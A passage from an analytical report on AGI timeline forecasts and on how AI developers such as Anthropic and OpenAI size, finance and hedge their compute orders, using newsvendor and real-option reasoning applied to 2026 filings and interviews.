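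The group's dates have moved a lot during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029. The change followed METR's estimate for Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but a forecast that can move by more than a year in one quarter is a poor basis for ordering a data centre that takes two years to build.

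Survey forecasts have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median AI researcher in the latest large survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. Respondents to the same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116. Changing only the wording of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

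A review that language models drafted, and that researchers at the RAND Corporation directed and revised, covers surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. All three have shifted towards earlier dates, which the review treats as a meaningful signal. That seems fair, but the methods aren't fully independent, since survey respondents, traders and modellers all react to the same new AI systems.

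The main criticism in the review is that the field has almost no resolved AGI forecasts by which to judge accuracy. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release, and few outsiders test the influential models. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date, and choosing in advance which observations would force a rethink. Their examples are AI that completes several-week software projects without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

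### The case against dating AI by compute

Sceptics have a good answer to the claim that Cotra's method worked apart from one bad input. Estimating how quickly compute grows is the easier part of the problem, because there are records of chips, budgets and efficiency. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the harder part is estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It also argues that later forecasters who built on her model improved it mainly by replacing the biological anchors with their own estimates.

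This objection goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If nobody knows how the brain's operations, a genome's size or evolution's total computation relate to the compute needed to train an AI, averaging the three doesn't tell us how much is needed. The average has a median and a spread, as a measurement would, but these mostly reflect how its author divided her uncertainty among the three. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant before that much compute was available, much as extra money could not have bought a working aeroplane a few years before engineers knew how to build one.

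Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break has come so far, and that the odd anchors made little difference. The lowest and highest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. This doesn't show that the middle anchor was right. If the true requirement is several OOMs away from it, agreement among the remaining inputs doesn't correct the error.

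The sceptics are right that forecasters can't work out the threshold from compute alone, but the growth rate is still useful when the threshold is uncertain. A forecaster who spreads probability over a wide range of thresholds should expect more to happen in a decade when effective compute grows by ten orders of magnitude than in one when it grows by four.

Newer forecasting models still rely on a guess, but about a different quantity. The AI Futures Project no longer asks how many FLOP evolution performed, but it still has to assume that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20× or 32× speed-up in programming, and no company has observed either. This assumption is easier to check because companies can measure today's speed-up and track how it changes. If Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is badly wrong, the error should be visible within a year, whereas six years after Cotra's report there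 is still no direct measurement of how much compute transformative AI requires.

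## How AI companies decide how much compute to order

A company ordering a data centre has to forecast its own revenue as well as AI's abilities. Dario Amodei explained how Anthropic does this in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

### Amodei's bankruptcy arithmetic

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, reaching $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it wanted for late 2027. If it trusted the trend, it could order $1 trillion of compute a year, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years.

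Amodei said that if revenue then came to $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Growth of 5× a year instead of 10×, or 10× growth that came a year late, would be far worse. He therefore chose to order enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue instead of trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

The $800 billion example is harsher than necessary because in it Anthropic would spend all of its expected revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei describes a company that spends two-thirds of its revenue on compute. The table shows what each order would leave for all other costs.

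| Outcome at the end of 2027 | Revenue | Left after a $1 trillion order | Left after a $667 billion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10× a year | $1,000 billion | $0 | $333 billion |
| Slightly slower growth | $800 billion | −$200 billion | $133 billion |
| Growth of 5× a year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$417 billion |
| Growth of 10×, one year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$567 billion |

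With the smaller order, the company survives a 20% shortfall in revenue. It still fails if growth is 5× a year or the boom comes a year late, so Amodei's conclusion holds.

Planners call the range of possible future demand the *cone of uncertainty* because it widens the further ahead they look. Anthropic's finance chief uses the term for his decisions about compute in *Krishna Rao* (2026), an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best. Suppose growth over one year has a median of 5×, and one standard deviation is a factor of 2. Growth then has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 2.5× and 10×. Over two years, the median is 25×. If a bad first year doesn't make a bad second year more likely, the two-in-three range is 9× to 67×. If slow growth tends to persist, the range is 6× to 100×, and a company that starts with $10 billion of revenue could end up with anything from about $60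 billion to $1 trillion.

### Should someone who expects powerful AI buy more?

Dwarkesh Patel thought Amodei's caution was hard to reconcile with his forecasts. Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a system. If banks and drug companies were slow to use it, he argued, the AIs could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

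Amodei was cautious about ordering compute mainly because of timing. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the technical breakthrough by one year, two years or even five, because a new medicine, for example, still has to go through trials and manufacturing. A company that bought $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if genius-level AI came in mid-2028, and the world couldn't produce that much compute anyway.

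Amodei also asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve substantially more than $300 billion. Dwarkesh Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Patel then suggested that Anthropic's purchases would suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei disagreed and said it was hard to see how the industry's revenue wouldn't reach trillions before 2030. They were partly talking about different dates, since Patel was considering how much compute a company should want by 2029, while Amodei was explaining an order for 2027.

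### The order as a newsvendor problem

Inventory theory has a standard model of this decision, called the newsvendor problem. A street seller has to buy the day's newspapers in the morning and can't return any that are left over. The seller should keep adding papers until the expected profit on one more equals the expected loss. This gives a simple rule:

probability that demand is no higher than the order = lost margin ÷ (lost margin + cost of idle capacity)

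Lost margin is the profit a seller misses by ordering one unit too few, and the cost of idle capacity is what it loses by ordering one unit too many. If the two are equal, the best order is the median forecast. If lost margin is larger, the seller should order above the median.

Amodei gave round numbers that fit this rule. His example company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, or $3 for each $1 of serving compute. Ordering $1 too little compute loses $2 of margin, and ordering $1 too much wastes $1, so the company should order enough to meet demand up to the 67th percentile (2 ÷ (2 + 1)).

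In the growth forecast above, the 67th percentile lies 0.43 standard deviations above the median, which means growth of 5 × 2^0.43, or about 6.7×. The company should order enough compute for revenue to grow 6.7×, even though its median forecast is 5×.

The rule also clarifies the disagreement between Amodei and Patel. The best order depends on where the 67th percentile falls and not on how good the best outcomes are. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance of spectacular growth, it should order the same amount whether spectacular means 15× or 1,000×. Only when the chance of a boom by the delivery date exceeds one in three does the size of the boom start to matter. Amodei's dates for the breakthrough and for the revenue that follows make trillions by the end of 2027 look less likely than that. (This assumes the margin is the same in every outcome. Prices would probably rise in a boom, which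 would justify a somewhat larger order.)

Patel's better argument is that spare compute would not sit idle. If AI could earn money without outside customers, a company would lose almost nothing by having more compute than its customers needed, so it should order as much as suppliers could provide. A real country of geniuses could earn money this way, but the models that Anthropic would have to run if the breakthrough came late could not.

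### Commitments, reserves and rivals

The basic rule is too simple for a data centre because compute contracts last for years, not a day like newspapers. The table shows how the best order changes with the assumptions when the growth forecast stays the same. All costs are per $1 of yearly serving compute.

| Assumption | Cost of a shortage | Cost of an excess | Percentile | Growth to order for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
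| Amodei's round numbers | $2 | $1 | 67th | 6.7× |
| Research recovers 40% of the cost of idle chips | $2 | $0.60 | 77th | 8.3× |
| Customers who leave stay away for a second year | $4 | $1 | 80th | 9.0× |
| Competition cuts prices by a third | $1 | $1 | 50th | 5.0× |
| Excess capacity stays idle for two years | $2 | $2 | 50th | 5.0× |
| Excess capacity stays idle for five years | $2 | $5 | 29th | 3.4× |

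A five-year commitment leads a company to order less because the effects of ordering too much can last longer than those of ordering too little. A company that orders too little can order more next year, so it loses a year or two of margin. A company that orders too much has to keep paying until demand catches up. If demand is late, that may take a year, and the company can shrink its next order. If demand has levelled off, the company may pay for idle chips for all five years.

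A company orders even less if it also limits its potential losses to what it could survive. The newsvendor rule maximizes average profit over many orders, but a bankrupt company can't order again. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue wants to be able to pay for its compute in all but the worst 10% of outcomes.

1. At the 10th percentile, revenue grows 2.1×, to $21 billion.
2. With $10 billion of reserves to spend in that year, the company can pay for $31 billion of compute.
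3. In Amodei's example, each $1 of total compute supports $1.50 of revenue, so $31 billion is enough for revenue of $46 billion, or growth of 4.6×.

The company should therefore order for 4.6× instead of 6.7×. If revenue might stay at $21 billion for five years, the reserves have to last all five years, and the order falls to 3.4×. These figures exclude salaries and other costs, which would lower them further.

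Amodei has described a test of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations if demand is weak. He probably meant that the company has to be able to survive that scenario, not that it orders only enough compute for it. Under the newsvendor rule, ordering so little would make sense only if an excess cost nine times as much as a shortage. It would also contradict his statement to Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had bought enough to benefit from "pretty strong upside worlds".

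Competition mostly pushes orders up. Amodei has said that a shortage could send customers to competitors, and a customer that has rebuilt its software around another company's model may not come back soon. In the table, losing a second year of margin raises the order from 6.7× to 9.0×. A rival that orders first may also take chips that nobody can replace for a year or more. But if every company orders more for these reasons, the industry may have too much compute and need to cut prices, which would lower the margin that justified the orders.

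### Dividing compute between research and customers

Anthropic can run its work on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and its managers meet every day to divide capacity among model development, internal use and customers.

According to Amodei, AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it, because they choose their total compute in advance and demand then determines how much is left for research. If customers want less than expected, research gets more than half of the compute and the company trains better models. If they want more, research has to manage with less.

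He thinks the share for research should settle somewhere in the middle, because the returns to research compute are logarithmic. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion of a $100 billion budget gives researchers 1.4 times as much compute, or 0.15 orders of magnitude more. At the 12 ECI points per tenfold increase seen in Meta's early Llama models, that would add less than two points. Taking the $20 billion from the compute that serves customers would cost $60 billion in revenue.

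The same reasoning shows how valuable research has to be to justify half the budget. Let *V* be the yearly value to the company of a tenfold increase in research compute. When the company already spends *R* on research, the next dollar is worth *V* ÷ (2.3 × *R*), where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The split is right when that equals the $2 of margin from another dollar of serving compute:

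*V* = 2 × 2.3 × $50 billion = $230 billion

An even split therefore makes sense if a tenfold increase in research compute is worth about $230 billion a year to a company with $150 billion of revenue. That is a lot, but a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose most of its customers.

With logarithmic returns, research should keep a fixed share of the budget only if *V* grows with the company. If *V* stayed at $230 billion while the total budget doubled, the best research budget would still be $50 billion, and its share would fall to a quarter. It is plausible that *V* grows with the company, because a better model is worth more to a company that can sell it to more people.

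Growing research budgets also explain how a developer can lose money on profitable models. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. If the company meanwhile spends $10 billion training the next model, it still makes a large loss.

Anthropic puts a much larger share of its compute into research than the half in his example. In October 2026, the company published its accounts in an S-1, the prospectus US companies file before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that $2.4 billion of this, or 27%, went to serving customers. Epoch AI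 estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025.

Revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, or $6.80 for each $1 spent on serving. Under the newsvendor rule, a company with that margin should order at the 85th percentile, or for growth of about 10× in the example. Serving was so profitable that Anthropic should have moved compute from research to any customers it was turning away, unless it expected research to earn more later. The high research share suggests that Anthropic valued better models very highly, or that it had fewer unserved customers than the talk of a shortage implied.

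### Anthropic's orders in 2026

Demand in 2026 soon exceeded what a cautious forecast would have allowed for. Anthropic began the year with annualized revenue of about $10 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized. A company that had used the basic newsvendor calculation to order compute for 6.7× growth over the whole year would have run out by the third quarter.

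Anthropic responded by buying compute wherever it could, including from a competitor. In May it agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*). By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

| 2026 | Revenue | Spending on compute | Revenue per $1 of compute |
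|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | $1.70 |

(The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The third-quarter spending comes from Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and includes other infrastructure.)

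Anthropic's third quarter conflicts with Amodei's claim that underestimating demand leads to profit. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million because it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. In Amodei's example, a company that runs short can't rent more compute, so it serves fewer customers or does less research. A company that can rent at short notice pays a higher price instead of losing the sale. If short-term compute costs twice the contract price, the shortage costs $1 instead of $2, and the best order falls from the 67th percentile of forecast demand to the median. But this works only if somebody has compute to spare, which is least likely when the whole industry is short.

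It is hard to say how many sales Anthropic lost to the shortage, because a company that sells out learns only that demand was at least as high as its capacity. Revenue growth slowed from 2.5× between the first and second quarters to 1.5× between the second and third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and to models that customers liked less, with a possible seasonal effect. If he is right, more compute would not have increased growth much.

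The slowdown also shows how wide the range of possible revenue is. Over a year, revenue would grow 38-fold at the second quarter's rate but 4.6-fold at the third quarter's. A planner who extrapolated from the latest quarter would have cut the compute order by a factor of eight within three months.

#### Could Anthropic survive a slump?

Anthropic has greatly increased its compute orders. In late 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. Reports on its October S-1 gave totals of between $542 billion and about $800 billion, depending on which leases and deals they counted. An amendment dated 10 November puts all its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, at $900.9 billion.

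The headline figure is a poor measure of the risk, because the payments extend to 2045. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts these fixed commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion or more, which Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity. By contrast, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice.

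The filings contain enough to estimate what would happen if revenue stopped growing altogether.

1. Revenue stays at $68 billion a year. Costs other than compute stay near the third quarter's level, about $30 billion a year.
2. In the first year Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on its commitments and loses about $33 billion.
3. The remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages $117 billion a year, so the yearly loss rises to about $79 billion.
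4. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz, which would run out around the end of 2028.

The estimate is rough, because Anthropic probably pays some of its other costs in shares, could cut spending on research staff, and may raise more money, but will also sign more contracts. Still, a company that could survive two years without growth is not relying entirely on the trend continuing, so the filings support Amodei's description of his planning. To support $117 billion of compute a year at his ratio of $1.50 of revenue per $1 of compute, Anthropic needs revenue of about $176 billion, 2.6 times the third-quarter rate. That is a modest assumption for a company that grew almost sevenfold in nine months, though Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

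### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI has planned for more compute than Anthropic, with less revenue to pay for it. Parekh puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in July 2026, while Greg Brockman had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year. That is roughly 80 cents of revenue for each $1 of compute, less than half of Anthropic's ratio in the third quarter. Investors have to cover the difference, so OpenAI's plans depend more on their confidence than Anthropic's do.

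OpenAI has revised its long-term figure several times, and reports of it differ.

| Figure for compute spending through 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Target given to investors in February 2026 | $600 billion |
| Forecast reported in July 2026 | $750 billion |
| Presentation to investors in July 2026 | $856 billion |
| Bernstein's estimate of disclosed contracts, November 2026 | $614 billion |

The $750 billion forecast comes from Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and the $856 billion forecast from Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan also reports that the July presentation lowered the forecast of OpenAI's cash burn to $278 billion. To expect higher compute spending but lower cash burn, OpenAI must also expect more revenue or lower costs elsewhere.

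Bernstein estimates that OpenAI could spend $614 billion on computing infrastructure through 2030, assuming every known contract runs on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The estimate includes deals worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, some of which run past 2030. If this estimate and the $750 billion figure are both right, OpenAI has already contracted for about four-fifths of the $750 billion and can still decide on the rest as its revenue becomes clearer.

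Even these plans imply a sharp slowdown in growth. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with $50 billion, spending grows about 1.6× a year, compared with a tripling in 2026. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5× a year, so the compute OpenAI pays for would grow about 2.3× a year. OpenAI's power target implies a similar rate. The company told investors in April that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, 16 times the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025. With 40% more work per watt each year, its compute would grow about 2.4× a year. At these rates, a thousandfold increase would take about eight years.

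OpenAI still reported a shortage after raising its forecast. In September 2026, the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026) described the company's compute as "very insufficient" for developing and running large models. A larger budget for 2030 doesn't give customers more compute in 2026. OpenAI's planned 3.2 GW site in Georgia will have its first few hundred megawatts in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026).

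Unlike the newsvendor, who gets every paper ordered, AI companies also face uncertain supply, because data centres need permits and can arrive late. In the US elections of November 2026, candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres won important races. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI then discussed revising its expected capacity for 2027. Days later, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). The two reports are compatible, since a company can keep building and still expect some sites to open late. A company that expects delays has a reason to order from more suppliers than it would otherwise need.

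### Companies that can afford to be wrong

The largest technology companies can order closer to the basic newsvendor amount because one bad year would not ruin them. Early in 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. All three have large businesses outside AI whose profits can absorb a loss, and they can use spare chips for advertising, search or cloud customers. In the earlier example, the need to survive a bad outcome reduced the best order from 6.7× to 4.6×, but a company with large enough reserves can ignore that limit.

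Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's suppliers. They rent it compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they could put their own needs first when compute is scarce, which is when a shortage would hurt Anthropic most. These suppliers also depend on Anthropic and OpenAI, because part of the capacity they are building is for the two developers. Their own orders are therefore partly bets that the developers' revenue forecasts are right.

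## Contracts and staged building that limit the cost of error

Nobody can forecast demand for compute well enough to order the right amount two years ahead, but companies can reduce the cost of their mistakes. They can pay a little now for the option to build later, and they can arrange for other companies to own the hardware. Anthropic does both. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had, by the end of June, signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

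### Paying for the right to build later

A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Suppose a company is considering a second site that costs $50 billion, about the price of a gigawatt of capacity. The site is equally likely to be worth $100 billion or $20 billion.

1. If the company commits now, it gains $50 billion in the good case and loses $30 billion in the bad one. The average gain is $10 billion.
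2. If it pays $5 billion for land and a power connection, it can wait and build only in the good case. It then gains $50 billion half the time, which is worth $25 billion on average, or $20 billion after paying for the option.

Waiting also delays the opening, which costs the company money only in the good case. Waiting is still better unless the delay costs more than $20 billion in that case.

A delay can become that expensive within about a year. On Amodei's round numbers, a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year and earns a margin of twice that if it serves customers full-time, so a delay would cost $20 billion after 8 to 12 months. Parekh estimates that each month's head start is worth $1.3 billion. If that applies to a site of this size, a delay would cost $20 billion after about 15 months. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the company expects to learn a lot about demand fairly soon.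 Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish sites sooner, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*.

The option is worth more when demand is harder to predict. In each row below, the site is worth $60 billion on average.

| Value in the good and bad case | Average gain from committing now | Average gain from waiting, before any cost of delay |
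|---|---|---|
| $70 billion or $50 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 billion or $20 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $120 billion or $0 | $10 billion | $30 billion |

This is relevant to the disagreement between Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel. A small chance of very rapid growth shouldn't change a company's firm order under the newsvendor rule, but it can justify buying an option. Suppose the site has a 20% chance of being worth $200 billion and is otherwise worth $10 billion. Building now loses $2 billion on average, while securing land and power first gains $25 billion. A company that takes the chance of a boom seriously can therefore buy a lot of land while ordering chips cautiously.

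Anthropic's version of this strategy is called Anthropic Direct. The company's stock-market filing, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), describes securing data-centre space early and delaying chip orders "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Most of the money goes on chips. In the projects Epoch AI studied, developers borrowed about $11 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, while the chips took up to $35 billion per gigawatt.

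If the company spends $11 billion of the example's $50 billion on a building and adds chips only in the good case, it gains $50 billion half the time and loses $11 billion the other half. The average gain is $19.5 billion, almost the same as with bare land, and the company no longer has to wait for construction once demand is clear. But buildings and power come with long commitments. Some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so it could still be paying for a site it doesn't need long after the chips would have been obsolete.

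### How Anthropic financed its first gigawatt

The study by Epoch AI, from August 2026, follows the $50 billion buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic needed both chips and buildings, and raised the money for each separately. For the chips, the arrangement works like this:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the purpose, borrows $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic.
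3. The investors hand over the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers part of any remaining loss.

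The stages average about $2.2 billion each. They protect the lenders, whose money at risk never much exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. They protect Anthropic less, because it has already promised to lease the systems, and staging gives a real option only to a party that can stop the later stages.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
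|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

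If the tenant at the Lake Mariner site misses rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or pay to end the lease. In return for this support, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75% on the site's $3.2 billion of debt. Epoch AI suggests that the lenders are worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's support. TeraWulf has promised to fund completion, but Google's support begins only when the lease does.

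### Who pays if demand fails

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the chip company owes the full $34.5 billion. This is worse than any likely case, because Anthropic will be repaying early stages while later ones are still arriving. Broadcom has reported that it would pay at most $29 billion. Who loses money depends on the resale price of the used racks.

| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
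|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0 | $2.5 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $25 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| $0 | $29 billion | $4.5 billion | $1 billion |

Lenders with Broadcom's guarantee are safe in almost every case, so they accept less interest. The A2 rate is 2.75 percentage points below the B rate, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on what the guarantee saves, because A2 lenders would be safer than B lenders even without it. They get their money back first, and the B lenders absorb the first $4.5 billion of losses. If being first in line were worth one percentage point on its own, the guarantee would account for only 1.75 points, or $420 million a year.

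Comparing interest rates leaves out how much money was available, though. Investors lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, but nobody knows whether they would have lent another $30 billion on the same terms. If not, the guarantee made the deal possible for Anthropic as well as lowering its interest bill.

Customers can provide guarantees too. Meta has contracted to buy any chips that the cloud company Nebius can't sell to others. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said at a panel run by The Information that the contract lets his company borrow based on Meta's credit.

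### Leases, chips and smaller sites

Anthropic's contracts differ a lot in how easily it can leave them. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end its fixed commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. But either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay roughly $9 billion during the notice period, out of a possible total of $120.5 billion.

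The same clause lets SpaceX leave. SpaceX would have the strongest reason to do so if another customer offered to pay more, which is most likely when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most. The clause therefore gives Anthropic flexibility if demand falls, but makes its supply less secure when demand is high.

Extension rights avoid that problem because only the tenant can use them. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner lasts ten years and includes two five-year extension options. Fluidstack can therefore keep the capacity for twenty years if demand holds up, but it has committed to pay for only ten.

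Anthropic can also switch between suppliers because it uses several kinds of chip, which now include AMD's, as Forlini reports. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. Switching helps if one supplier is late or raises its prices, but not if Anthropic has ordered too much from all of them.

In August 2026, Anthropic signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta, a seven-month-old startup. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Anthropic's purchases as more like a hedging strategy than ordinary dealings with vendors. Having more suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them, but Volta is too new to have much of a delivery record.

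Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies have been looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts while gigawatt projects run late. Replacing one gigawatt would take 33 to 50 of these sites. Each is about the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, which is plenty for serving customers because separate requests can run in different buildings. Smaller sites also let a company add capacity gradually.

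Moving chips between research and customers helps a company more when demand rises than when it falls. Serving customers took 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so the company could have doubled that capacity and still left nearly half of its compute budget for research. If customers leave, Anthropic can give their chips to researchers, but the research won't bring in money soon enough to pay the rent on those chips.

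A firm can protect itself more directly against a slump by having its customers make commitments as well. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses discounts for signing multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is only 15% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year from October 2026, and customers may spread their purchases over several years. Bigger discounts would bring in more commitments but also reduce the margin that made the compute worth ordering.

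### The same slump would hit every guarantor

These arrangements limit what Anthropic could lose, but most of them only shift the loss to someone else. If Anthropic walks away from a cluster that nobody else wants, the money is still lost. A guarantee reduces the total loss only if the guarantor can put the hardware to better use than a liquidator could. Google probably can, because it runs its own services on TPUs, but it would have less use for them if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

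Guarantees are safest when the guarantor covers many unrelated risks. Suppose Broadcom guarantees ten equal deals, each with a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that at least half fail is about 1 in 600. If all ten deals depend on the same demand for AI, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 10. The average loss is the same in both cases, but Broadcom could easily absorb the usual losses in the first and might not survive ten defaults at once. The price of used racks would also collapse just as most of the guarantees came due, as in the lower rows of the default table.

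Broadcom's other business with Anthropic adds to this risk. Forlini reports that Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing, which Zinner describes as a credit line for paying Anthropic's rent. In a slump, Broadcom could lose chip sales, lose money on unpaid loans and have to pay out on its guarantees, all at once.

Google is in a similar position as a supplier, shareholder and guarantor. It has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, but part of that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google can delay the money if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far, but it can't count on all of the money if sales slump.

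Rating agencies have noted the risk but don't sound very alarmed. S&P called Broadcom's first guarantee a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on its credit, according to Newsquawk. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that repeated deals over a short period would increase the risk.

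Suppliers' problems could also hurt Anthropic while its own sales are growing. About $214 billion of the commitments in its November filing, nearly a quarter of the total, can be canceled or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding financing. Anthropic doesn't control much of this flexibility. For instance, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building, in which case Anthropic would owe nothing for that portion but wouldn't have the compute to sell.

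### Will financing limit growth?

Epoch AI takes this buildout as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Apollo (2026) announced the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW of capacity. Epoch AI expects later deals to be larger and cheaper if early ones go well, because lenders will have a payment record to judge by.

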